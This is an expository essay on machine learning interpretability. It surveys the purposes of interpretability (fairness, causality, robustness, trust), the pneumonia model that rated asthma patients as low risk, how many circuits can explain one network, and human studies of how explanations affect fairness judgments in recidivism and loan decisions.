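# Defining interpretability by its purposes: causality, fairness, robustness, usability and trust

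## Why interpretability is described by what it is for

A machine learning system is interpretable, roughly, if a person can understand how it arrives at its outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". This definition leaves open what counts as understandable, who the human is, and how to measure success. Nine years later, the term still has no settled definition. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) calls the formal conditions for an interpretable model an open question, and Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds no consensus even on whether "interpretable" and "explainable" mean different things.

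Researchers have mostly described interpretability by what it is for instead of defining it formally. They want to know whether a model treats people fairly, whether it will work reliably in use and whether they should trust it, and they hope that an understandable model will help them find out. European law similarly describes an explanation by its purpose. An Austrian mobile telephone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment in the case, the explanation owed to such a customer must enable them to understand and challenge the decision.

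### A loan decision and its explanation

Suppose a lender holds records of ten thousand past loans. Each record gives the borrower's income, the debt ratio (the share of available credit in use), the number of late payments in the past two years, and whether the borrower repaid. A training program adjusts the internal numbers of a mathematical function until its output, a probability of repayment, fits the records as closely as possible. The resulting function is the trained model, and its inputs are called features.

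The lender might restrict training to functions simple enough to print on a card. For example, each applicant starts with 100 points, loses 10 for each late payment and another 15 if their debt ratio exceeds 40%, and gets the loan if they have at least 70 left. An applicant with two late payments and a debt ratio of 45% scores 65 and is refused. Anyone can check the arithmetic and see that one fewer late payment would have changed the result. A model whose own workings a person can follow is called a transparent model.

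The lender might instead train a neural network with many thousands of internal numbers. For the same applicant, the network outputs 0.71, below a cut-off of 0.80, and nobody can usefully retrace that calculation by hand. So the lender applies a separate method to the trained network to get a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output produced after training and from outside the model. One common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its influence on the output. If the network's average output is 0.86, the attribution might list late payments at −0.12, debt ratio at −0.05 and income at +0.02. Adding these figures to the average gives 0.71, and they look like the reasons for the refusal.

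An explanation gives the real reasons for a decision only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model actually computes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a post-hoc explanation can never be perfectly faithful. If it were, it would equal the model, and a lender could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and a loan applicant cannot tell which group they are in.

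An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model reached them, because two functions can give the same answers from different features. Suppose late payments cluster in certain postcodes. A rule that used only postcodes might then reproduce most of the network's refusals, even though the network never received a postcode. It would be false to tell an applicant that they were refused because of their address. Rudin made this point about criminal justice, and concluded that for high-stakes decisions people should build transparent models instead of explaining opaque ones. That advice is hard to follow for many current systems, since nobody knows how to build a large language model that is transparent by design.

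### Lipton's diagnosis

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers regularly claimed a model was interpretable but seldom said what that meant. Either everyone agreed on a definition that no one had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". Lipton's reading of the papers favoured the second explanation, chiefly because researchers' reasons for wanting interpretability were reasons for wanting quite different things.

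Many papers give trust as a purpose of interpretability. Lipton argued that if trust means confidence that a model predicts well, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. Trust might also mean feeling at ease with a model, or being willing to hand over control to it. In the last case, a lender should care about which applications the model gets wrong, as well as how many. If a network errs only on applications that loan officers would also misjudge, the lender loses nothing by handing decisions over to it, but a network that fails on easy cases needs human supervision.

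Other researchers hoped to find causes by interpreting models. But models are trained only to learn associations, and two variables may be associated because an unobserved factor affects both, so the patterns a model learns don't prove anything about causes. Lipton allowed that scientists might still draw hypotheses from a readable model and test them by experiment.

The motive he called transferability concerns whether a model will keep working outside the conditions of its training data. He used credit scoring as an example. The American company FICO trained its credit models with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and gave interpretability as a reason. But borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting a higher credit limit while spending the same amount, which raises their score without making them more able to repay. A readable model does not prevent this kind of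 gaming and may well make it easier.

Sometimes the user wants information more than a decision, a motive Lipton called informativeness. For example, a diagnostic model that points a doctor to similar past cases can help even if it doesn't reveal how it works. Some people want assurance that decisions are fair and ethical, which accuracy figures do not give. Someone who wants to contest a refusal needs reasons specific enough to be proved false, and a way to change the decision if they are.

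In Lipton's account, these motives all arise when a model's test score doesn't fully capture the real aim. A standard test score needs only the model's predictions and the true outcomes, so someone who has seen the score and still asks for an interpretation must want something that predictions and outcomes leave out. Lipton's example was hiring, where an employer wants productivity, ethics and legality but can easily quantify only productivity. This explains why descriptions of interpretability so readily become lists of purposes, which are the aims that nobody managed to include in the score.

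Lipton was equally sceptical about the techniques. He argued that "transparent" covers at least three ideas: a person can step through the model's whole calculation in reasonable time (simulatability), each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning (decomposability), or people can prove things about the training procedure, such as that it always settles on a single solution (algorithmic transparency). A linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, is algorithmically transparent. With thousands of features, though, it is no longer simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very long list of rules. Individual weights can also be misleading. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

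Lipton recommended that anyone who claims interpretability should fix a definition, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state its objective and show evidence that it meets it. His follow-up, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), added that researchers rarely ask the people whose demands they cite what they want, or whether a trained model could supply it. For example, if the public insisted that whoever decides on loans must understand what a loan is, no explanation technique could make a model fitted to past records acceptable. Some of the purposes people attach to interpretability may also be impossible to meet by explaining a model.

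### Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposal

In *Why Interpretability*, a workshop talk on joint work with Kim, Doshi-Velez compared asking for interpretability to asking for "good predictions". The request is reasonable but useless until someone turns it into a concrete need, such as high average accuracy on new data. The 2017 paper tried to make the request for interpretability concrete. It treats interpretability as a means of checking other desiderata (things people want from a system) and defines each in a line or so. The right-hand column below applies these definitions to the lender's model.

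| Desideratum | Meaning in Doshi-Velez and Kim | For the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Protected groups do not suffer discrimination | Members of one ethnic group do not face refusals that others would escape |
| Privacy | The method protects sensitive information in the data | Nobody can extract a past borrower's income from the model |
| Reliability and robustness | Performance reaches a certain level despite variation in parameters or inputs | Predictions stay good when applicants round their incomes |
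| Causality | The change in output that the model predicts after a perturbation also occurs in the real system | Paying down debt improves repayment by about as much as the model predicts |
| Usability | The system provides information that helps users accomplish a task | Loan officers catch more mistaken refusals |
| Trust | The system has the confidence of its human users | Loan officers are willing to act on the prediction |

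Doshi-Velez and Kim claimed only that interpretability can help people make a qualitative judgment about whether a system has properties such as fairness and robustness. Their one example is an explanation that exposes a possible problem because it does not correspond to any causal structure. An explanation can reveal a flaw, but when it reveals none, the model may be sound or the explanation may have left the flaw out.

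They also said that researchers on fairness and privacy had written formal criteria and then made rapid progress without needing interpretability. On this view, explanation is a fallback that is needed less as formal criteria improve. But *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) lists parts of fairness that no explanation of a model can address, including who framed the problem, where the data came from and who is responsible for the outcome.

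Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanation is needed because of incompleteness, a gap between what people want and what they have written down as the system's objective or its tests. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which can be measured and reasoned with, as engineers do when they estimate a missile's position. A lender with only two hundred records can likewise calculate how uncertain its predictions are. But if the lender never specified that excluding an entire neighbourhood is unacceptable, that calculation will not reveal the omission, and more records will not fix it.

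They gave five examples. A scientist wants knowledge but cannot completely state what it is, and so asks for explanations that can be turned into knowledge. In safety, nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail, let alone test them all. In ethics, a notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode, and there may be biases that nobody considered in advance. For example, no one intended to build gender bias into word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software, and people discovered it only afterwards. Objectives can also be mismatched, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. The last example is a trade-off between two aims, such as privacy and prediction quality. It fits the idea a little less well, since both aims may be fully specified, but people still don't know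 how much of one they must give up to gain more of the other, so they have to decide case by case.

They thought explanation was unnecessary where there is no such gap, or where the gap has little consequence. Their examples were advertising servers, the sorting of post by postal code, and aircraft collision avoidance, where long study and use have given people confidence in an imperfect system. Collision avoidance is also their example of a trusted system, so by their account a system can earn trust without explanation.

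### Three ways to test an explanation

If interpretability is a means to an end, someone has to check that it serves that end. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation by how closely the test resembles real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with real users doing the real task. It gives the strongest evidence but is also the most expensive kind of evaluation. Researchers can test an explanation meant for diagnosis by checking whether doctors diagnose patients better with it. They can test a system that gives homework hints by looking at students' marks in a later test. A good experiment also compares the system with explanations written by people, since those may help just as much.

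Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task, so that lay volunteers can replace specialists. In forward simulation, a volunteer sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a variant, the volunteer also sees the output and must find a change to the input that would alter it, which is close to what someone refused a loan wants to know.

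In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher doesn't test the model with people but computes a proxy measure, a quantity that stands in for interpretability, such as the number of features in the model. By this measure, the lender's card, with two features, is more interpretable than a card with ten. The comparison is easy and exact, but using it assumes that someone has already shown, with human subjects, that fewer features make a model easier to understand.

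Doshi-Velez and Kim asked that the type of evaluation match the claim, and that results at each level of evaluation inform the others. They also proposed building a large table of real tasks against methods to discover which qualities matter for which tasks. Most of this has not happened. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms in the title or abstract that suggested testing with people, and only 128, or 0.7% of the total, had done any. The search was crude because it looked for a word such as "user" or "human" just before one such as "evaluation" or "interview", so it missed studies described in other terms. Suh and colleagues pointed out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%.

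A narrower survey found user studies in a larger share of papers. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about each paper, and its answers matched the researchers' in 88% of a sample of 25. User studies appeared in 11% of the papers, as did formal definitions of what the explanation was meant to achieve. By contrast, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 77% proposed a new method. At the main conferences, the share of papers with user studies is probably closer to one in nine than to one in 140, which is still small for a property defined by human understanding.

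Practice looks much the same. Of 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 58.8% named greater trust among their goals, but 11.8% had run a user study, and 44.1% reported not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation. Even so, 44.1% found that the methods had helped significantly, though people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer. Some theorists see a more basic problem than missing experiments. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, object that neither Lipton nor Doshi-Velez and Kim gave a formal way to verify that a model is interpretable.

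### Model, explanation and person

Of the desiderata in the table, fairness, privacy, reliability, robustness and causality are properties of the model, while usability and trust depend on the person who works with it. None of them is a property of the explanation, although most explainability research produces and tests explanations.

In *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), Murdoch, Singh and colleagues offered terms that distinguish these. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned, which is close to faithfulness. An interpretation is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into its problem. The lender could have a faithful account of a bad model, or an account of a good model that is faithful but that no applicant can understand. Zhong argues more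 generally that making information about a model visible does not make the recipient understand it, and that whether they do is an empirical question.

Ordinary vocabulary blurs all this, and "robust" is the worst offender. For Doshi-Velez and Kim it describes a model whose performance survives variation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, used it for explanations: similar inputs should receive similar explanations. To measure this they took an input x, searched its close neighbourhood for the point x′ that makes the following ratio largest, and reported that largest value:

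‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here E(x) is the explanation for x, a list of attribution numbers, and the bars denote distance. A large value means that a tiny change in the input can change the explanation a lot. In one test, a photograph of a dog was altered almost imperceptibly. The classifier gave the same breed with almost the same probability, 0.7308 before and 0.7307 after, but the map of influential pixels changed markedly. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) reports that most current methods give similarly unstable explanations, even when the underlying model is robust.

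It is safer to use two terms: model robustness for performance that holds up when inputs or surroundings change, and explanation stability for similar explanations of similar inputs. More stable explanations are not always better. *ExSum* (2022) describes a decision tree that sends the values 2.99 and 3.01 of one feature down different branches, where it may use entirely different features. A faithful explanation has to change abruptly between those two inputs. The lender's card behaves similarly at a debt ratio of 40%. An applicant at 39.9% loses no points for debt and one at 40.1% loses 15, so nearly identical explanations would be wrong about at least one of them.

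Robustness and fairness can also describe explanations themselves. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call explanations robust when different methods produce the same explanation in comparable contexts. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that some papers use "stability" for what others call robustness, or even "fidelity", which usually means faithfulness. The same paper also describes a form of fairness for explanations. Explanations are unequal if they are more accurate for some demographic groups than for others, even if the model's decisions treat those groups equally.

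The meaning of "trusted" shifts even more, because the word can describe the model, the explanation or the person's attitude. Lipton's first reading of trust was confidence in a model's performance, which a good record can justify. For Doshi-Velez and Kim, a trusted system is one whose users feel confident in it, and users can feel confident in a bad system. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, note that some papers call an explanation "trustworthy" when they mean faithful. They separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their invented example, a system highlights words in a text as its reasons. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users will find the meaningful words more convincing, so they will follow the model only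 when it is right and do better at their task, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

Similarly, a survey finding that the lender's applicants trusted the network more after seeing its attributions would be evidence about the applicants. The survey could have the same result even if the attributions named the wrong features.

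## Causality: the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, a project spanning several institutions compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, describes home treatment as antibiotics and a call to the doctor if the patient felt no better. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived. The researchers nevertheless judged the networks too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression instead.

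Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explained why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project had also tried a rule learner, which was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors worry more about pneumonia patients who have asthma, so the rule seemed backwards. The researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up this pattern, the neural networks had surely picked it up too, in a form that nobody could see.

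### Why the rule was true and still dangerous

The rule described the records correctly. According to Caruana and colleagues, asthma patients who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general run of patients. The paper gives no figures for this, so take some invented ones. Suppose 90% of asthma patients get intensive care and 4% of them die, while 10% get ordinary care and 20% of them die. The observed mortality of asthma patients is then

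0.90 × 4% + 0.10 × 20% = 3.6% + 2.0% = 5.6%

Suppose also that 10% of other pneumonia patients die. A model trained on these records will rate asthma patients as the safer group, which is accurate for the care they received. But if hospitals act on the rating and give all asthma patients ordinary care, 20% will die, more than three times the predicted share. This figure assumes that the few asthma patients who got ordinary care were otherwise like the rest. If doctors had kept only the mildest cases out of intensive care, more than 20% would die.

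Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those patients also got intensive care. The 5.6% prediction is correct for them, so a model corrected to predict 20% would appear less accurate. More such records would only make the 5.6% estimate more precise.

Two different quantities are involved here, and the standard notation keeps them apart:

P(death | asthma) = 5.6%

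P(death | asthma, do(ordinary care)) = 20%

The first is the death rate among asthma patients under the care hospitals actually gave them. The "do" in the second stands for an intervention in which every asthma patient gets ordinary care, whatever the doctors would otherwise have chosen. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) describes Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's ladder of three kinds of question: seeing (what goes with what), doing (what an action would change) and imagining (whether this patient, who died at home, would have lived in intensive care). Ordinary machine learning answers questions of the first kind, but triage depends on the second. A model can be very accurate at prediction and still be badly wrong about the effect of an action. *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy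 ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) calls this contrast prediction accuracy versus intervention accuracy.

The asthma case differs from the hidden common causes that Lipton warned about. Ganguly and colleagues say that one variable has a causal effect on another if setting the first to different values changes the probabilities of the second. By this definition, asthma had a causal effect on survival in those hospitals, because it got patients into intensive care. The triage plan would have removed the care that protected them. A feature can therefore cause good outcomes and still be a bad guide to a decision, if the decision interferes with how the feature produces those outcomes.

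### A model that doctors could edit

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of model on one of the old datasets. It is a generalized additive model, which means that it adds up separate contributions from each feature, and they extended it with contributions from pairs of features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log odds. β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that assigns risk points to every value of one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for combinations of two features, such as age and cancer. One extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms. The training program fits the single-feature curves first, then ranks the 1,035 possible pairs by how well they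 account for the remaining error and keeps the best 10.

The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. It had 46 features from medical histories, physical examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. On the 4,352 patients set aside for testing, the model reached an AUC of 0.858, or 0.854 without the pairwise terms. Boosted trees reached 0.849, random forests 0.846 (both combine many decision trees) and logistic regression 0.843. A later abstract by Caruana, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the additive model was also as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s on these data. On this task, the readable model was no less accurate than the others, though the margins were small.

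A doctor sees the model as 56 graphs, where a higher value means more risk. The asthma graph showed lower risk for patients with asthma, as the old rule did. The doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph so that asthma adds risk, without changing the rest of the model.

The graph does not show how far to move the asthma term. With the invented figures above, and asthma as the only feature, the model would put asthma patients 0.63 points below the others. Deleting the term would rate both groups at 10%, half the risk asthma patients would face under ordinary care. The right value would be 0.81 points above the others. The data cannot supply this number either, since none of the 46 features records what care a patient went on to receive. It has to come from someone who knows about asthma, or from a study that compares patients by treatment.

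The 1990s researchers could also have repaired the neural networks, perhaps by retraining them without asthma patients or without the asthma feature. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, a network might have learned to rate pregnant women as low risk because they, too, had received aggressive treatment. The additive model later gave this worry some support by assigning lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain, patterns the original study had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, but wanted further investigation before changing either term.

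The graphs showed associations, and people used medical knowledge to judge their causes. The graphs show a drop in predicted risk for asthma and a rise for cancer, without marking the first as an effect of treatment and the second as an effect of disease. People rejected the asthma result because it contradicted what they already knew. Where they knew less, they could only guess at the causes. Predicted risk jumps at about age 67, which might reflect retirement and a change of insurance, and again at about 86, which might reflect how doctors treat the very old or might be an artefact of the model. Caruana and colleagues warned against reading the curves causally, and noted that some would change if the model were retrained with other features added or removed.

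A misleading term that agreed with medical opinion would probably have gone unnoticed. The researchers knew about the asthma pattern before they looked for it in the new model, and they did not test how many such terms doctors would find unaided among 56 graphs. The case shows that a readable model can let people with the right knowledge spot a dangerous association before anyone is hurt, but how reliably this happens is unknown.

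### Causes inside the model

An explanation can also make a causal claim about the model instead of the patients. The asthma term causes the additive model to give lower scores, even though asthma does not protect patients. Changing a patient's asthma entry from yes to no raises the score by exactly the amount on the graph, leaving aside any pair terms that involve asthma. An explanation can therefore be completely right about causes in the model and useless, or even harmful, as an account of causes in the world.

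Claims of this kind are harder to establish for a neural network, which computes its output through layers of units called neurons, each holding a number. To test whether a neuron matters, researchers intervene by setting its value to zero (ablation) or replacing it with the value it takes on another input (activation patching). They then let the rest of the network run as usual and see whether the output changes. Anyone with access to a network can run thousands of such experiments on it, whereas randomly withholding intensive care from asthma patients would be unethical.

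*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Pearl's ladder to this work, using a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If a pattern inside the network predicts refusal, this shows only that information about refusal is present there. If changing the pattern changes how often the chatbot refuses, then the pattern has an effect under the conditions tested, but this does not show that it is *the* refusal mechanism or that it will respond the same way to a new kind of attack.

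Causal conclusions also depend heavily on the choice of intervention. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked out 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But overwriting the 12 neurons with their values from questions about other countries barely changed the answers, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that they held facts about particular capitals.

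Even a well-chosen intervention may leave open what a neuron represents. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a gender here and the English gives none, so the masculine "el" is a legitimate choice, but the model may have chosen it because it associates doctors with men. If researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine output, and every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, the neuron could equally well be detecting doctors or males. The model is biased if the neuron detects doctors, because it is then deciding gender by profession, but if the neuron detects males, the model is only expressing gender, as Spanish grammar requires.

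Switching the neuron off cannot distinguish the two readings, since "el" would disappear on either one. It would help to test an input where they lead to different predictions, such as a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse. Lee and colleagues accordingly ask that an interpretation predict what happens on unfamiliar inputs before anyone acts on it, and they cite a refusal feature that was found in chat conversations but failed on ordinary web text. Joshi and colleagues make the more general point that if sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, no method can identify one apart from the other.

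"Doctor" and "male" are confounded in this neuron, much as asthma and intensive care are confounded in the hospital records. But we can easily test "doctor" and "male" separately by writing a sentence about a female doctor.

### Whether there is only one causal account

The doctor neuron is a made-up case with two candidate descriptions. Several groups have counted how many causal accounts real networks allow, and the number can be very large. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With only two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough to check nearly everything. They searched for circuits, parts of the network that do the job when everything else is removed, and found 85 that worked perfectly. On average, each circuit allowed more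 than 500 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One can compute XOR as "at least one input is on, but not both", or as "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". These are different computations with the same outputs. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms, and both got perfect scores on the standard intervention test in many different places in the network. The number of possible interpretations rose with network size and fell when networks were trained on several functions at once. None of the networks in the main experiments had exactly one circuit interpretation.

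They acknowledged that toy networks may be unlike language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, an early language model, on a common test task. If John and Mary are out together and John hands a drink to someone, the model should name Mary. They found two circuits that each did this with 100% accuracy. One used 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96. With either circuit removed, the rest of the network performed at chance.

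The circuits still had little in common when Chen and colleagues removed the search's instruction to avoid overlap. Across 20 runs from random starting points, the circuits shared just 20 connections out of 6,560. Some parts mattered more than others. In the full network, removing any one of three particular connections had almost no effect, while removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%.

A second study by Yavuz suggests that the number of alternatives varies with the question. Yavuz gave models puzzles such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar), and overwrote 12 neurons to make the model name the main character, Simba, instead. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that four neurons were enough in one model. Across three models, 13 of the 15 low-confidence answers could be changed by either of two separate subsets, compared with 4 of the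 13 high-confidence answers. The models were small, the puzzles were few, and Yavuz chose the dividing line between low and high confidence after seeing some of the data.

Causal abstraction is the formal version of looking for an algorithm in a network. The researcher looks for a mapping from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, such that intervening on a variable and intervening on its counterpart in the network lead to the same output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping may be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm fits every network that performs the task. The experiments even matched an algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the match evidently came from the mapping.

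One reply is to restrict which mappings are allowed. With linear mappings, Sutter and colleagues got a near-perfect match only for the fully trained model. This is reassuring if networks store information linearly, but there is evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways, so the restriction is an assumption about how networks work. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend causal abstraction but accept that one has to specify which mappings are admissible, and they use generalisation and prediction as guides. Sutter and colleagues point out that their proof does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a mapping from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs, though they did score the mappings in their experiments on examples held back from training.

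*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that explanations need not be unique, because an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction and different levels must give different interpretations. That is true, but Méloux and colleagues held the level fixed and still found competing explanations. The evidence is mixed on whether such explanations differ only on the surface. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits carry out identical functions in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the circuits it compared, produced by different but defensible choices of analysis, were not functionally interchangeable. Both results may be right, since the two papers varied different things, but for now it seems unsafe to assume that either holds in a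 new case.

Chen and colleagues take the middle position that each circuit is meaningful and has real effects, but that nobody should present it as the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers show all the explanations that fit the evidence, instead of one chosen arbitrarily.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic reply that rival explanations do no harm as long as each lets people predict and control the model. This seems right when the explanations give the same predictions in every case that matters. The two readings of the doctor neuron give the same predictions for every sentence in the training data, but different ones for female doctors, the case that prompted the question.

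## Fairness: judging a recidivism model by its explanations

Doctors rejected the asthma term because they knew enough about asthma to see it was misleading. Racial bias might seem easier to catch, since people need no medical training to object to it. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested whether lay people could find it in a recidivism model, which predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime.

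The records come from Broward County, Florida, and are linked with COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American judges. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS frequently overestimated the risk of African American defendants. Dodge and colleagues trained their own logistic regression on five features: race, age, seriousness of the charge, number of prior convictions and any juvenile convictions. Their model was right in about 67% of test cases.

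The participants were 160 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read the profiles of six defendants, guessed whether each would reoffend, and then saw the model's prediction with an explanation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly.

### Four explanations of the same prediction

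Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation. An input-influence explanation listed the features with rows of plus or minus signs to show how strongly each feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. A demographic explanation gave percentages from past records, such as the share of people with more than ten prior convictions who had reoffended. Both are global, meaning they describe the model or its training data as a whole.

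Sensitivity and case-based explanations are local, meaning each concerns a single defendant. A sensitivity explanation listed changes to the defendant's profile that would have reversed the prediction, such as fewer convictions or a different race. A case-based explanation gave the number of past defendants with an identical profile and the percentage of them who had done what the model predicted.

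The researchers varied the fairness of the predictions in two ways. First, some participants judged a model trained on the raw records, in which being African American added 0.177 to the log odds of reoffending, while others judged a model trained on records adjusted to reduce racial bias, which changed the weight to −0.036. Second, two of the six defendants in each set were people for whom changing only their race reversed the raw model's prediction. A weight of 0.177 can reverse a prediction only in borderline cases, for example by moving the probability from 48% to 52%. The researchers found 23 such cases among roughly a thousand.

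Participants rated the raw model as less fair than the adjusted one, and they gave lower fairness ratings to predictions that depended on race. Local explanations exposed these individual cases better than global ones, and the sensitivity style produced the largest difference in ratings. This makes sense because readers can see directly in a sensitivity explanation that a white defendant would have received a different prediction. With an input-influence explanation, they have to work out that the defendant is close enough to the borderline for race to matter. No style was clearly best at exposing the bias of the model as a whole.

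Case-based explanations received the lowest fairness ratings overall, though the difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance. One participant objected that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom barely half had reoffended. In 16% of test cases, most of the people identical to the defendant had done the opposite of what the model predicted.

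Participants' fairness ratings also depended on their prior beliefs. About a third (33.1%) considered using race to predict crime fair or neutral. This group did not rate the raw model as less fair than the adjusted one, and explanations that revealed the role of race did not lower their ratings. Participants who trusted machine learning in general gave higher ratings, especially when they saw global explanations. An explanation can show that race changed a prediction, but participants disagreed about whether that was wrong.

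The participants were not judges, and the study made the bias easier to find than it would be in practice. One in three of the defendants they saw had a prediction that would have changed if their race had been different, compared with about one in 45 in the test data. For everyone else, race would not appear in a sensitivity explanation, even though the model used it in every calculation. A reviewer who read ten such explanations at random would have about a four in five chance of seeing no mention of race. Dodge and colleagues suggest combining the styles, using global explanations to examine the model and local ones for individual cases.

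### From noticing bias to correcting it

A fairness rating is an opinion about a model. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, describes one study in which explanations lowered perceived fairness when they revealed an uneven distribution and raised it when they revealed an equal one. People who respond this way are responding to evidence relevant to fairness, but they may not make fairer decisions as a result.

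Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured both. They analysed predictions by 350 people about whether loan applicants would repay on time, made with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead. Some of the universities were women's colleges, so university acted as a proxy for gender, meaning that it carried information about gender.

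Feature attributions helped participants recognise the bias when gender was listed, but not when the model used university as a proxy for gender. In both versions, participants who saw attributions accepted fewer women than those who saw only the model's advice. People could see that the model was unfair and still follow it more closely, perhaps because the attributions helped them rationalise its advice. Their decisions also became more accurate, probably because the researchers had built a link between gender and repayment into the data.

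The researchers then told participants that the model was biased. In the university version, some also learned which colleges were associated with women. Without attributions, this fuller warning led participants to call the model unfair but did not change how they treated women. Participants who had both warnings and attributions accepted more women. They seem to have needed the warning to know that the model was biased and the attributions to see where the bias affected a particular applicant.

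A more direct approach is to explain the bias itself. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people to make mock parole decisions about profiles based on the COMPAS data. They decided alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus a chart showing how strongly the AI was biased and against whom. On average, a participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates by 26.6 percentage points without AI advice, 16.7 with advice alone, and 11.1 with both advice and the chart.

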